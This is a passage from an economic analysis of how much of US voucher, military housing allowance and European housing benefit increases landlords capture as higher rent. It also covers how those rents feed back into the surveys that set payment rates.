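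A drug whose Medicaid share was 10 percentage points higher cost about 7 per cent more in 1997 and about 10 per cent more in 2002. Duggan and Scott Morton calculated that without the pricing rule, the average non-Medicaid prescription for these drugs would have cost 13.3 per cent less in 2002.

Duggan and Scott Morton would ideally have followed prices as a drug's Medicaid share suddenly changed, but the shares moved too slowly. They had to compare different drugs instead, and the ones Medicaid patients use might be expensive for other reasons. Doctors might also prescribe costlier drugs to patients who don't have to pay. To deal with this second problem, Duggan and Scott Morton predicted each drug's Medicaid share from the proportion of people with the relevant illnesses who were on Medicaid. The estimates were similar or larger, although those for 1997 were no longer statistically significant.

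They also repeated the analysis for the 200 best-selling generic drugs, whose makers have much less control over prices, and found no sign that a larger Medicaid share meant higher prices. This supports their explanation, because other possible causes, such as high costs or expensive prescribing habits, might have affected generics too.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Leaving out nine HIV drugs reduced the 2002 estimate by about a third. Duggan and Scott Morton also couldn't get data on the rebates manufacturers pay to Medicaid, so they probably overstated Medicaid's share of sales.

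Medicaid does stop its price for an existing product from rising faster than inflation, but a new strength or form of the same drug starts with a new price. Among newer drugs, those with more than $200 million in Medicaid sales gained new versions at over twice the rate of those with less than $50 million.

Most landlords, like makers of generic drugs, have little influence over the average, whereas the manufacturer of a patented drug controls the entire price that Medicaid averages. If a landlord who owns one of a town's 1,000 rental homes raises its rent by $100, the average rises by 10 cents. If the payment rate then goes up, every landlord whose tenants receive the payment can benefit, but only the one who raised the rent risked an empty home. A median is even harder to influence, because raising a rent that is already above the median doesn't change it.

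A large landlord could have more influence where the sample is small. For the 2020 military allowance, GAO found that 788 of 1,806 combinations of area and home type (44 per cent) had fewer sampled homes than the minimum target. Staff choose the homes by judgement rather than at random, and management companies are among their sources. The Defense Travel Management Office says the contractor confirms the details with landlords or on property managers' websites.

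Suppose a sample contains 11 homes, with rents of $900, $920 and so on up to $1,100. The median is $1,000. If a company that owns the four homes renting for $920 to $980 raises each rent by $100, the median becomes $1,040. Because the military survey covers vacant homes, the company would only have to raise the asking rents on those four while the data is being collected. It would lose money if the homes stayed empty, and the department's smoothing might remove some of the increase. The plan would be profitable only if the company had many other military tenants whose rents would rise with the allowance. Several owners using the same rent-setting software might have a similar influence. This calculation shows that such a plan is possible, but it isn't evidence that any landlord has tried it.

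### What should weaken the response

Extra demand raises rents less when builders can respond with new homes. In the pay review, CNA cites its own 2002 study of the military allowance on Oahu, Hawaii, and in Clarksville, Tennessee, near Fort Campbell. The number of homes near Fort Campbell had grown significantly over the previous decade, so a higher allowance there would have been more likely to lead to new homes instead of higher rents. When a base expands suddenly, though, rents can rise long before builders finish new homes.

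Vacant homes help hold rents down sooner, especially where tenants keep what they save. A service member who keeps the savings can use a cheaper home nearby to bargain for a lower rent. A voucher holder whose rent is below the ceiling saves nothing by moving to that cheaper home, so a landlord with a vacancy may attract the tenant more easily with a newer kitchen than with a lower rent.

When few tenants receive a subsidy, their extra demand hardly affects the market. In 2004 voucher holders made up about 2 per cent of the average census tract (a neighbourhood of around 4,000 people). Even with the island's inelastic supply, a subsidy to 2 per cent of tenants would raise rents by less than 2 cents per dollar. General demand therefore can't explain the 46 cents that Collinson and Ganong estimated for voucher holders. They also found no significant relationship between changes in HUD's rates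 and changes in other tenants' rents at the time. Price discrimination fits both findings better, and a landlord can practise it with a single voucher tenant.

Housing agencies try to keep higher payments from raising rents by checking that each rent is reasonable. An official at one agency told Collinson and Ganong that staff enter a home's size, age and number of bedrooms into a website, take the three most similar listings and offer the landlord the middle rent. Another agency required landlords who wanted a higher rent to produce three current leases with unsubsidised tenants in the same building. Agencies have good reason to be strict, since their budgets are usually fixed and lower rents let them help more families.

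These checks should catch a landlord who charges a voucher holder more than the neighbours pay. They are less useful when rents have risen across an area, because the comparable homes will be more expensive too, or when the comparable listings come from landlords who also set their rents by the voucher ceiling.

US Air Force housing offices in Europe could reject a home if the rent was excessive, until the Pentagon removed that power from its travel regulations. A month after the Air Force told its European bases about the change, an officer in Kaiserslautern, Germany, told Stars and Stripes that a steady number of landlords were raising rents on new contracts. Existing tenants had some protection, because German law bars increases during the first 15 months of a lease. Another official expected the change to encourage more landlords to list homes with the housing office. If those homes were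 more expensive than the ones already listed, the average rent on the office's list would have risen even if no individual rent had.

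## How much of a payment increase landlords have captured

Economists have measured how rents respond to housing payments in several countries. Their estimates of the share landlords capture range from almost none to most of the increase, partly because they measured different rents. Suppose a voucher ceiling rises by $100 in a town where two recipients each rent a home for $900. One stays, and the landlord raises the rent by $20. The other moves to a better home at $980. A neighbour without a voucher still pays $900.

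A researcher who tracks the rent on the home of the recipient who stayed will find an increase of 20 cents per dollar. One who averages both recipients' rents will find 50 cents, because the average rose from $900 to $950. One who studies tenants without vouchers will find no increase. Only the 20 cents is pass-through, because only that increase is a higher rent for an unchanged home.

### The 2005 correction to voucher ceilings

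The best American evidence comes from 2005, when HUD corrected a decade of errors in its rates. The rate rose by 24 per cent in the quarter of cases with the largest upward corrections and fell by 7 per cent in the quarter at the other end. Much of the change made up for old errors, so it should have had little to do with how rents would change next. Collinson and Ganong used records of every voucher household to compare 12,333 combinations of county and home size over the following six years.

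By 2010, landlords were receiving 46 cents more from the average voucher holder for every extra dollar on the ceiling, with a margin of error of about 6 cents. Rents climbed gradually over the first four years. The homes were hardly any better. A quality score based on the building's size, age and type and on neighbourhood rents rose by only 5 cents per extra dollar, and voucher holders did not end up in less poor neighbourhoods.

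The increase was much smaller, at 15 cents, among some 800,000 homes that voucher tenants occupied throughout. This is the closest thing to a published estimate of pass-through for vouchers, but it is probably too low because officials know what they used to pay for these homes, which helps them refuse increases. They have no such record for landlords new to the programme, whose homes aren't in the sample. If one of those landlords used to charge a private tenant $900 and now charges a voucher holder $950 for the same home, the extra $50 is pass-through that the estimate leaves out.

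The 46-cent estimate is probably too high because it includes the effect of recipients moving to better or simply more expensive homes. Subtracting the measured improvement in housing quality leaves 41 cents. The true pass-through for vouchers therefore probably lies between 15 and 41 cents.

The 46 cents is the rise in rent per extra dollar on the local payment ceiling, which matters when applying the estimate to another programme. Local agencies set the ceilings and passed on only part of HUD's changes, so an extra dollar on HUD's rate added only 58 cents to the ceiling by 2010. Recipients' rents rose by about 27 cents per dollar of HUD's rate. When Collinson and Ganong made their calculation in percentages, they found that a 10 per cent higher ceiling led to 4.6 per cent higher rents. At the 2004 averages of $618 for the ceiling and $495 for the rent landlords received, a $62 increase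 in the ceiling would have raised the rent by $23, or 37 cents per dollar.

The main threat to the study is that HUD may have raised its rates most where rents were about to grow anyway. Voucher rents were roughly flat from 2002 to 2004, which is some evidence against this. Collinson and Ganong also compared homes of different sizes within the same county, since a local boom would affect both. In that comparison, rents rose 50 cents for each dollar increase in HUD's rate.

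They found almost the same response to an earlier change. In 2001 HUD raised its rates from the 40th percentile to the median in 39 metropolitan areas, hoping to help voucher holders leave the poorest neighbourhoods. Ceilings rose by 11 per cent on average, and recipients' rents rose by 47 cents for each dollar added to the ceiling. At the time, HUD was surveying about 100,000 voucher households a year about broken heating, mould, cockroaches and other problems a landlord might fix. Measured quality rose by 4 cents per dollar, but the margin of error runs from a fall of 14 cents to a rise of 22, so better homes could account for almost half of the rent increase.

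### Where the figure of 13 to 20 cents comes from

Some economists cite a much lower estimate from a June 2013 draft of the same research, in which Collinson and Ganong put the response to the 2005 correction at 13 to 20 cents per dollar. The headline figure in the published version is more than twice as high, but the two figures measure different kinds of rent.

| Effect of an extra dollar on the ceiling | 2013 draft | 2018 article |
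|---|---|---|
| Rent, same home and same tenant | 13 cents | 15 cents (both groups together) |
| Rent, same home and new voucher tenant | 20 cents | |
| Rent, all voucher holders | 41 cents | 46 cents |
| Measured quality | 14 cents | 5 cents |

The estimate for all voucher holders went up slightly because Collinson and Ganong changed their method. They had noticed that, before 2005, voucher rents were rising in places about to get a lower rate and falling in places about to get a higher one. In the article they adjusted for each area's 2004 rate, which removed this pattern.

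The fall in measured quality matters more. The draft's quality score used areas of about 150,000 residents to describe location, while the article's used census tracts of about 4,000. Subtracting quality from rent gives 27 cents in the draft and 41 cents in the article, and the difference comes largely from how the two economists chose to measure housing quality.

The draft also contains two checks on whether landlords were really charging more. Rents also rose among larger landlords, whose accountants and auditors would make it harder for them than for small landlords to secretly share the increase with tenants. And because agencies' budgets were fixed, places with higher ceilings ended up with fewer vouchers, which should have pushed rents down if landlords had been competing for voucher holders in a separate market.

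### ZIP-code ceilings in Dallas

In early 2011, after a court settlement, HUD replaced the single voucher rent ceiling for the Dallas area with one for each ZIP code. Ceilings fell by as much as 20 per cent in cheap neighbourhoods and rose by as much as 30 per cent in expensive ones. According to Collinson and Ganong, between 2010 and 2013 voucher rents moved in the same direction as the ceilings, by 57 cents for each dollar of change. Measured building quality also moved in that direction, by the equivalent of 19 cents, so 38 cents of the rent change was not matched by a change in measured quality.

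For tenants who moved, the draft estimated 37 cents per dollar of HUD's rate after one year. The published estimate would be about 35 cents on the same basis, so the two are close. For tenants who stayed in the same home, the draft estimated only 5 cents, partly because those renewing a lease in a cheaper ZIP code had a year before the lower ceiling applied to them.

The average voucher rent hardly changed across the metropolitan area. It fell by $19 a month in Dallas and by about $8 in neighbouring Fort Worth, which kept a single ceiling. Most voucher holders lived in cheap ZIP codes, so the reform would have saved money if nobody had moved. Instead, the savings paid for moves to better neighbourhoods. Tenants who moved chose areas that scored 0.23 standard deviations higher on an index of neighbourhood quality, which covered crime, schools, poverty, unemployment and single parenthood. Violent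 crime improved the most. Counselling for 303 of the households might explain about a fifth of the overall improvement.

An analyst who looked only at the Dallas average would have concluded that landlords ignored the ceilings. The ZIP-code estimate also has a weakness, because it assumes that the gap between voucher rents in cheap and expensive neighbourhoods would otherwise have stayed the same for three years while the housing market was recovering from a crash.

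### Tenants who get no help

Higher payments can also affect tenants outside the programme. *Housing Vouchers and the Price of Rental Housing* (Eriksen and Ross, 2015) reviews a 1970s experiment in which every household with a low enough income in Green Bay, Wisconsin, and South Bend, Indiana, could claim a housing allowance. Researchers found no significant difference between rents there and in similar cities, but landlords became more likely to repair homes that fell short of the programme's minimum standards.

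The allowance in that experiment did not depend on what the tenant spent on rent. Eriksen and Ross treat this as a reason to doubt that the result applies to modern vouchers, but it makes the result especially relevant to American service members, who can also keep any allowance they don't spend on rent. Still, the evidence comes from two medium-sized Midwestern cities half a century ago.

Susin (2002) reached a very different conclusion about vouchers, estimating that they had raised the rents of unsubsidised tenants by 16 per cent in the poorest third of neighbourhoods. He divided neighbourhoods into thirds by income and estimated how rents in each third had changed between 1974, when the national programme began, and 1993. He compared metropolitan areas that had many vouchers per poor household with those that had few. The rent increase would have cost low-income tenants without vouchers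 $8.2 billion, while recipients gained only $5.8 billion.

The 16 per cent effect is very large for such a small programme. Even in 2004, only about a tenth of voucher households lived in census tracts where vouchers covered more than 9 per cent of homes. Critics pointed out that cities with many vouchers may have differed in other ways that raised rents. The homes in the poorest third of neighbourhoods had also changed a good deal in 19 years, so some of the effect may reflect better housing.

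Eriksen and Ross tried to avoid both problems by tracking the rents of 8,388 individual homes in 134 areas over a shorter period, from 1997 to 2003. Between 2000 and 2002 Congress funded many more vouchers, which increased the total by 18 per cent on average. Fresno, California, got 38 new vouchers for every 1,000 rental homes, while 18 metropolitan areas got none.

Overall, rents did not respond. Among homes that a voucher holder could plausibly afford, 10 per cent more vouchers added 80 cents to the monthly rent, and the margin of error included zero. But this average combined increases and decreases:

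| Effect of 10 per cent more vouchers | Change in monthly rent |
|---|---|
| Homes renting for less than 80 per cent of HUD's rate | –$7.32 |
| Homes within 20 per cent of HUD's rate | +$2.93 |
| Homes within 20 per cent of HUD's rate, in cities where supply responds little | +$17.87 |

Recipients seem to have left the cheapest homes for ones near the ceiling. The pattern is unlikely to reflect an existing trend, because the new vouchers did not predict rent changes before 2000 and had no effect on homes too expensive for voucher holders. The estimate for cities with tight supply is harder to believe. It implies that an average expansion in such a city raised rents near the ceiling by 4 per cent. The typical area gained only 4.5 vouchers per 1,000 rental homes, and it would be surprising if that alone had so large an effect. Eriksen and Ross acknowledge that those cities may have had other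 things in common.

These results can't be converted into cents per dollar, because Susin studied the number of vouchers rather than their value, as did Eriksen and Ross. A new voucher may add a household to the market, whereas a higher rate gives more money to households already there. Even new vouchers may add little demand. According to CBPP's *Vouchers Can Help Families Afford Homes, With Little Impact on Market Rents*, which argues for expanding the programme, one reason to expect a small effect is that most vouchers go to people who already rent.

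### ZIP-code ceilings after Dallas

HUD required 24 metropolitan areas, including Dallas, to use ZIP-code rates by 2018, and 41 more had to follow in January 2025. *Housing Vouchers and Neighborhood Effects* (Park 2025, draft in progress) used the later group as a comparison for the earlier one. Market rents rose by an extra 2 to 3 per cent in neighbourhoods where the new rate was higher than the old metropolitan one. Rents in cheap neighbourhoods did not change noticeably.

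Park found in an earlier paper on Dallas that rents rose in expensive areas and fell in cheap ones, according to the abstract in PRRAC's *Recent Articles on Small Area Fair Market Rents* (2024), a reading list from a civil rights research group. Park suggests that the results differ because existing tenants in Dallas had no protection from the lower ceilings and moved out of cheap areas sooner. But Collinson and Ganong's draft mentions the one-year grace period, so Dallas tenants had at least some protection.

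Vouchers may not have caused the whole increase in expensive areas. The average high-rent ZIP code in the 2018 group went from 171 voucher households in 2017 to 209 in 2023, and 38 more households seems too few to raise the median rent of an entire ZIP code by 2 or 3 per cent. The pandemic also occurred between Park's before and after measurements, and it may have affected the suburbs of the two sets of cities differently.

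Park gives clearer evidence on what happens when a ceiling falls. In the areas that switched in 2018, tenants bore at least part of the cut. By 2023, voucher households there were paying $29 a month more towards their rent than they otherwise would have. Higher incomes account for only $13 of the increase. Park attributes the rest to lower ceilings in cheap neighbourhoods, where some tenants had to make up the difference.

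The draft also contains weaker evidence, for its claim that ZIP-code rates stopped landlords in the cheapest areas from overcharging. The gap between HUD's rate and the median rent shrank there by about five percentage points, but HUD had lowered its rates in those areas, so the gap would have shrunk even if no landlord had changed a rent.

### Britain, France and Finland

European economists have reached opposite conclusions, even about Britain alone. Gibbons and Manning (2006) studied cuts to British housing benefit in the 1990s, and Fack (2006) studied housing benefit in France. According to Eriksen and Ross's review, both found that landlords captured a relatively large part of the subsidy. Brewer and colleagues later found that most of the loss from Britain's Local Housing Allowance cuts, which began in 2011, fell on tenants. The Resolution Foundation's central estimate for Britain,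 10p in the pound, is consistent with the later result.

The two British findings could both be correct. When the payment rate falls below the rent, the tenant must cover the difference immediately. The landlord lowers the rent only if the tenant would otherwise leave and nobody else would pay as much, which depends on how many other people are looking for a home. A landlord who mostly lets to claimants in an area where few others want to live is in a weaker position than one with a queue of working tenants. The results of either cut may not predict what would happen if the government now raised the rates, because landlords with a queue might be slow to reduce rents but quick to increase them.

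Finland's 2015 housing allowance reform allows a cleaner comparison. Until then, the allowance covered rent only up to a limit per square metre, which penalised small flats. With a hypothetical limit of €15, only €300 of the €500 rent on a 20-square-metre flat would count towards the allowance. The government replaced this limit with one on total monthly rent, so payments for small flats rose sharply compared with those for larger ones.

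In *The Incidence of Housing Allowances*, Eerola, Lyytikäinen and colleagues used records of every recipient to compare flats of 15 to 25 square metres with flats of 35 to 45 in the same local market. They found that the change had little effect on rents. Because the comparison was within local markets, a booming neighbourhood could not distort the result. But if tenants readily switch between the two sizes, an increase in demand might have raised the rents of both, and the comparison would have missed it.

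### Military allowances

CNA knows of only one study of how the US military allowance affects market rents, its own 2002 report on Oahu and the area around Fort Campbell. The researchers compared districts in the same housing area where many service members lived with districts where few did. If landlords were capturing the allowance, rents should have risen faster after an allowance increase in the districts with more service members. The researchers found little effect.

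The comparison has the same weakness as the Finnish one. Suppose an increase in the allowance raised rents by $30 in a district full of service members. Some civilians might then look for homes in the next district, pushing rents up by $20 there. The measured difference would be only $10. This would be especially serious on an island, where people who give up on one district can't move far. The study also covers only two markets, both more than 20 years ago, before landlords could check each other's asking rents on a phone.

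In a 2024 report on housing near bases, GAO found that counties with larger military populations tended to have higher median rents. This finding relates rents to the number of service members, not to the size of their allowance. Service members would add to housing demand even if the Pentagon paid them the same money as ordinary salary. The armed forces also have large bases in San Diego and Honolulu, where rents would be high without the military.

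Two other comparisons provide only limited evidence about landlords. Using civilian rents from 2019, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) found that the allowance for an E5 with dependents was about 47 per cent higher than the median rent of civilians of similar age and education, and about 20 per cent higher than that of civilians with similar incomes. Landlords might be charging service members more, but the members could equally be renting larger homes or keeping the difference. CNA found that most members off base don't live in the type of home their rate assumes, so most rents are unlikely to equal the allowance.

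RAND's *Reassessing the Basic Allowance for Housing for Army Personnel* (Asch, Ward and Absher, 2025) examined whether the allowance was adequate, not whether it raised rents. According to *Pentagon Should Update BAH Calculations to Insulate Against Large Rental Price Spikes*, an article from the military officers' association MOAA, the study found the allowance "generally adequate for Army personnel", though not necessarily when the market is changing fast. That caveat has some bearing on whether the allowance pushes up rents or follows them, because an allowance that lags behind a surge in rents can't have started it.

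In San Diego, rents had already surged before the E5 housing allowance jumped in January 2023. Over the next six months, Zillow's rent index rose by about 5 per cent, compared with about 9 per cent in the same months of both 2021 and 2022. These figures rule out a large effect on the city as a whole, but they could hide a modest one near the bases, because rents were cooling nationally and service members are a small part of a big city's market.

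### Why the estimates differ so much

The design of the payment probably matters most. The larger American estimates come from vouchers, whose holders usually gain nothing by renting below the ceiling. In the 1970s experiment and in the study of Oahu and Fort Campbell, tenants could keep what they saved, and researchers found little or no effect on rents. This fits the theory well, but the comparison isn't a fair test, because the voucher estimates are for recipients' own rents and the other two are for rents across a city or district. Vouchers had little measurable effect on market rents either. Collinson and Ganong arrived at their 15 cents by following the rents of individual homes, and nobody has done that for homes let to service members as the allowance changed.

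Leases and cautious officials delay the response of rents, so a study that ends after a year may underestimate the share landlords capture, as the 5 cents for Dallas tenants who stayed put suggests. Over a decade, however, builders can add homes and bring rents back down. No study here follows a single increase long enough to measure both effects.

Housing supply explains some of the variation between places. Eriksen and Ross found rent increases near the voucher ceiling only in cities where builders respond weakly to demand, though the size of those increases is doubtful. Supply can't explain everything, because Collinson and Ganong's 46 cents is a US-wide average that includes many places with plenty of land.

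The most persistent difficulty in measuring how much landlords capture is accounting for changes in housing quality. If a landlord fits a new boiler and raises the rent by $40, the tenant gets a better home for the extra money, but a researcher without data on boilers will count all $40 as captured. This tends to make estimates too high, especially in studies that compare average rents over many years. Following the same homes over time removes most differences in size and location, but it does not account for repairs and leaves out homes that enter the programme after the rate goes up.

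The table groups the results by whose rents they describe. Amounts are per dollar of the voucher ceiling unless otherwise noted, and a dash means the table gives no estimate.

| Change in payments | Same recipient home | All recipients | Other tenants or the whole market |
|---|---|---|---|
| US voucher ceilings corrected, 2005 | 15 cents | 46 cents | No significant change |
| US voucher ceilings raised in 39 areas, 2001 | – | 47 cents | – |
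| ZIP-code ceilings in Dallas, 2011 | 5 cents after a year, per dollar of HUD's rate | 57 cents | Up in expensive areas, down in cheap ones |
| ZIP-code ceilings in other cities, 2018 | – | – | Up 2–3% in expensive areas |
| US vouchers introduced, 1974–93 | – | – | Up 16% in the poorest areas (disputed) |
| 18% more US vouchers, 2000–02 | – | – | No overall change; up near the ceiling |
| Allowances in two US cities, 1970s | – | – | No significant change |
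| Housing benefit in France, and British cuts in the 1990s | – | Large share to landlords | – |
| British cuts from 2011 | – | Small share to landlords | – |
| Finnish reform, 2015 | – | Little effect | – |
| US military allowance, Oahu and Fort Campbell | – | – | Little effect |

### A range for the military allowance

Because the only direct study found little effect, a reasonable range for the share of an increase in the domestic military allowance that landlords capture has to start at zero. The upper end has to be estimated from theory and evidence from other programmes.

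The previous section's formula suggests that rents would rise by 33 cents per dollar if every tenant received a cash allowance and supply hardly responded. Service members are usually a minority of tenants, even in places known for their bases. Campaigners estimate in a Common Dreams opinion article that the 14,700 service members who rent privately on Oahu occupy 10.3 per cent of Honolulu County's rented homes. The true share is probably lower, because they appear to have assumed that no two members share a home. At 10.3 per cent, the formula gives an increase of about 3 cents per dollar for all tenants. In a district where half the tenants were service members, the increase would be about 17 cents.

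Rents for the same home rose by 13 to 20 cents for each dollar increase in housing voucher payments, although the tenants had little reason to resist. Service members have more reason to bargain, which should lower the figure for them. But no official checks whether their rent is reasonable, and landlords can look up the allowance for each rank, which could raise it.

Together, these estimates suggest that rent on a home let to a service member in the United States rises by 0 to 20 cents for each extra dollar of allowance, with a rise below 10 cents more likely where there are vacant homes nearby. For an isolated base with a tight market, it would be prudent to test about 33 cents as well. The range does not apply to privatised family housing, where the rent typically equals the allowance by contract, or overseas, where members can't keep any allowance they don't spend on rent. The voucher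 estimates of 15 to 46 cents are a better starting point overseas, though no one has measured the effect there directly.

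## How rents shaped by the payment return to the data

If a landlord near a base charges a service member an extra $20, next year's allowance changes only if the department's survey includes that rent or another rent it has pushed up. Pass-through is how much a higher payment raises the rent on a home, while the loop gain, or k, is how much a one-dollar rise in the payment rate raises the measured rent. Two programmes with identical landlords could still have very different loop gains if they count different rents.

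### From a single rent to the average

When a programme measures the average rent and only recipients' rents respond to the payment, the loop gain is:

k = recipients' share of the sample × pass-through

In the hypothetical town, recipients live in 40 per cent of the sampled homes and pass-through is 50 cents on the dollar, so k is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the mistaken $100 increase added $20 to the following year's data. If recipients lived in 30 per cent of the sampled homes, at the same pass-through, k would be 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. If they lived in 80 per cent and pass-through were 75 cents, k would be 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, and $60 of a $100 mistake would return to the data.

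Recipients' share of the sample can be very different from their share of the city. Suppose service members rent one home in ten across a city but half the homes in the districts around the base, and pass-through is 20 cents on the dollar. The loop gain would be 0.02 if the survey covered the whole city and 0.1 if it covered only those districts, even though landlords behave the same way in both cases.

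Other tenants' rents may rise as well, which adds a second term:

k = s × p + (1 − s) × q

Here s is recipients' share of the sample, p is the pass-through on their homes, and q is the rise in everyone else's rent for each extra dollar on the payment rate. If the other tenants in the town paid 10 cents more for each extra dollar, k would be 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26.

The loop gain also depends on whether the data track homes or people. When a recipient moves from a $900 home to a $980 one, the average rent across the market stays the same, because both homes are still in it, but the average rent that recipients pay goes up. Collinson and Ganong estimated that voucher rents rose 15 cents per dollar for homes that voucher tenants occupied throughout and 46 cents for all voucher holders. A programme that set its rate from its recipients' average rent could therefore have about three times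 the loop gain of one that tracked a fixed set of recipients' homes.

### Why a median can react more, or not at all

The military allowance starts from a median, which changes only when rents near the middle of the sample do. In a sample of nine homes renting for $800, $850 and so on up to $1,200, the median is $1,000. Recipients live in four of the homes. If the payment rate rises by $100 and their landlords raise rents by $50, the effect on the median depends on which four homes they live in.

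| Recipients' homes | Rise in the average | Rise in the median |
|---|---|---|
| The four cheapest | $22 | $0 |
| The four most expensive | $22 | $0 |
| Those at $900, $950, $1,000 and $1,050 | $22 | $50 |

The share of recipients and the pass-through are the same in each row, yet k for the median is either zero or 0.5. In a large sample, when the change in the rate is small, k is roughly the pass-through multiplied by recipients' share of the homes that rent for about the median. If recipients rent 30 per cent of all homes but 60 per cent of those near the median, a pass-through of 50 cents on the dollar gives a k of 0.3 rather than 0.15. The same applies to HUD's 40th percentile and Britain's 30th, using recipients' share of the homes near that percentile.

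Recipients may well be most common near the rent that the programme measures, because the payment rate makes homes up to about that price affordable. Eriksen and Ross found signs that when Congress funded more vouchers, demand moved from the cheapest homes towards those near HUD's rate.

Landlords who copy a published rate would have an even larger effect. Three of the nine homes might rent for exactly the payment rate of $1,000, with three cheaper and three more expensive. If the rate rises by $20 and the three landlords charging $1,000 follow it, the median also rises by $20. The loop gain is then 1, even though two-thirds of landlords have not changed their rents and the average has risen by only about $7. Nobody has shown that ordinary rents cluster at the military allowance, but if they do, fewer landlords would have to copy the rate to move the median than to move the average by the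 same amount.

### Whose rents each programme counts

| Programme | Rents in the data | Recipients' homes |
|---|---|---|
| US military allowance before 1998 | What members spent on housing | The whole sample |
| US military allowance today | Asking rents for vacant homes in areas where members live | Unknown, since the homes have no tenants yet |
| HUD's Fair Market Rents | Rents that recent movers report, updated with rent indices | Mostly included |
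| Britain's Local Housing Allowance | Rents payable by private tenants | Excluded, according to Shelter |

Officials still calculate the maximum overseas military allowance from the rents that members pay, much as they did for the domestic allowance before 1998. Critics of the old domestic system feared a feedback loop, and an economist tested their argument.

### When members' own spending set the allowance

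From 1981, the domestic allowance varied with what service members in each area reported spending on housing. *Housing Prices, Housing Choices, and Military Housing Allowances* (Fernandez 1998), a paper for CBO, gives the clearest account of how this worked. For each pay grade, the department set the allowance at typical spending in the area minus a fixed amount, equal to about 20 per cent of the national average, that members were to cover themselves. An extra dollar of typical spending therefore added a dollar to the area's allowance.

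Fernandez follows a married E4 who might be posted to any of three bases. The figures are illustrative but roughly match the mid-1990s. The new system in the table, which Congress enacted in 1997, pays for differences in the price of a standard home instead of differences in spending.

| Monthly amount | Fort Carson, Colorado | Schofield Barracks, Hawaii | Fort Polk, Louisiana |
|---|---|---|---|
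| Rent for the same apartment | $625 | $1,250 | $375 |
| Old system: allowance | $500 | $930 | $315 |
| Old system: spending on housing | $625 | $1,055 | $440 |
| New system: allowance | $500 | $1,125 | $250 |
| New system: spending on housing | $625 | $1,115 | $430 |

In Hawaii the E4 couldn't comfortably afford the apartment she had in Colorado, so she took one that was smaller, further away or in worse condition. The department's survey recorded the $1,055 she spent, but not that she was getting about 16 per cent less housing for it. Her allowance was $195 lower than it would have been under the new system. In Louisiana she chose a better home than in Colorado, and the old formula helped her pay for it. The formula gave $315 there, but a separate minimum allowance kept the actual payment at $375.

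Critics thought allowances could fall into a "downward spiral". In 1996 the *Air Force Times* described a vicious cycle in which members with low allowances rented cheaper homes, and the department then used the cost of those homes to calculate the next allowance. This could happen even if every apartment's rent stayed the same, because the measured cost of housing would fall as members moved into cheaper ones.

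Fernandez agreed that spending and allowances affected each other but argued that they would settle. In his example, the military moves many troops from Europe to Fort Polk, and rents there jump to the level at Fort Carson. Members already at Fort Polk have to pay more, so the allowance rises sharply after the next survey. Newcomers then choose more modest homes than the soldiers they replace, and the allowance falls with each survey. It stops falling when it reaches the Fort Carson allowance, because members with the same income who face the same rents make the same choices.

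His figures also give a rough estimate of the loop gain. In Hawaii, the new system pays the E4 $195 more than the old one, and she spends $60 of it on housing, or 31 cents per dollar. In Louisiana, she receives $65 less and cuts her housing spending by $10, or 15 cents per dollar. If the department had mistakenly cut an allowance by $100, spending would have fallen by about $15 to $31. The next survey would have repeated part of the mistake, as the critics described, but the error would have shrunk with each cycle instead of growing.

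The example leaves out any effect of the allowance on local rents. Including that effect would have made the loop stronger. The old rules also gave members less reason to bargain than they have now. A member who spent less than the full allowance could lose 50 cents of each unspent dollar, so a $100 rent reduction might have saved the tenant only $50. Congress dropped this penalty when it changed the system.

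The old allowances settled, but at the wrong levels. Fernandez estimated the allowances that would leave members with dependents equally well off regardless of local housing prices. Where prices were 60 per cent above the national average, as around Washington, D.C., the old allowances were 11 to 22 per cent too low, depending on pay grade. Where prices were 25 per cent below average, they were 12 to 26 per cent too high. The critics were therefore right that the system shortchanged members in expensive areas, but they gave the wrong reason. It did so mainly because members adjust their housing to local prices, which would have happened even if the department had calculated the allowance only once.

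### What the present military survey lets back in

Today, a member who rents a cheaper apartment doesn't directly lower the allowance, because the department prices a standard type of home. The reform greatly weakened the feedback loop through members' spending but did not close the one through landlords' prices. Members' choices can still affect the survey indirectly through the rules about which neighbourhoods it covers.

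The department surveys homes in the ZIP codes where 90 per cent of an area's service members live. If 92 per cent of members live in cheap inland ZIP codes and 8 per cent live by the sea, the survey can reach 90 per cent without any coastal homes. If a higher allowance then lets another 5 per cent of members move to the coast, the inland share falls to 87 per cent and the department has to add a coastal ZIP code. The median rent in the survey would probably rise, even if no rents changed.

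Members tend to choose expensive neighbourhoods. A CNA study for the Department of Defense found that in 74 per cent of housing areas, members lived in ZIP codes with higher median rents than those where civilians lived. The allowance may not be the reason, since members also earn more than the average civilian renter.

Another rule limits the survey to neighbourhoods where civilian incomes are comparable to military compensation, which includes the housing allowance. For an E5 with dependents and ten years of service, the allowance averages 55 per cent of basic pay and ranges from 26 to 121 per cent, depending on the location. Raising the allowance therefore raises the income that the department uses for comparison, and richer neighbourhoods may start to qualify. CNA doesn't say how close the incomes have to be, so the size of this effect is unknown. If the department fixed the list of neighbourhoods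 for several years, it could at least tell a change in rents from a change in the list.

Because the homes in the survey are vacant, the department can't remove recipients' homes from the sample. The loop gain depends on the share of landlords who expect to let to a service member and set their asking rents accordingly. Nobody has published an estimate of that share. If it were half, and those landlords captured 20 cents per dollar, the top of the range for domestic bases, k would be 0.1 using the average rent. It could be higher using the median if those landlords' homes were concentrated near the middle of the sample.

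Asking rents also react sooner than the rents of sitting tenants, whose leases may have months to run. CNA found that people who had moved within the past year paid on average 7.9 per cent more than other tenants. A survey of vacant homes suits newly arrived members, who have to pay current prices, but it also means that any response by landlords to one rate can quickly affect the next.

The companies that run privatised military housing are among those who contribute information to the survey, and they have an interest in the result because their rents typically equal the allowance. CNA doesn't describe what they contribute, and base housing offices and a contractor check the data. But if the department counted the companies' own rents, the measured rent for those homes would rise by a dollar for every dollar added to the allowance.

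HUD's rates affect a small part of the military system too. Fewer than 2 per cent of eligible members live outside the 300 housing areas. To set their allowances, the department sorts counties into 39 groups by HUD's Fair Market Rents and pays these members the allowance for surveyed counties in the same group. If vouchers pushed up rents in a remote county, the county could move into a more expensive group and its service members would receive more.

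### HUD's survey and its private rent data

HUD starts from rents that tenants report to the American Community Survey. To keep public housing out of the data, HUD finds the rent that three-quarters of public housing homes in each region fall below, and the Census Bureau drops every home that rents for less. This filter is crude because it selects homes by their rent, not by whether the tenant receives help. It removes some cheap private homes and keeps any voucher home whose tenant reports the full market rent. If a voucher tenant reports only their own share, that amount might fall below the cut-off.

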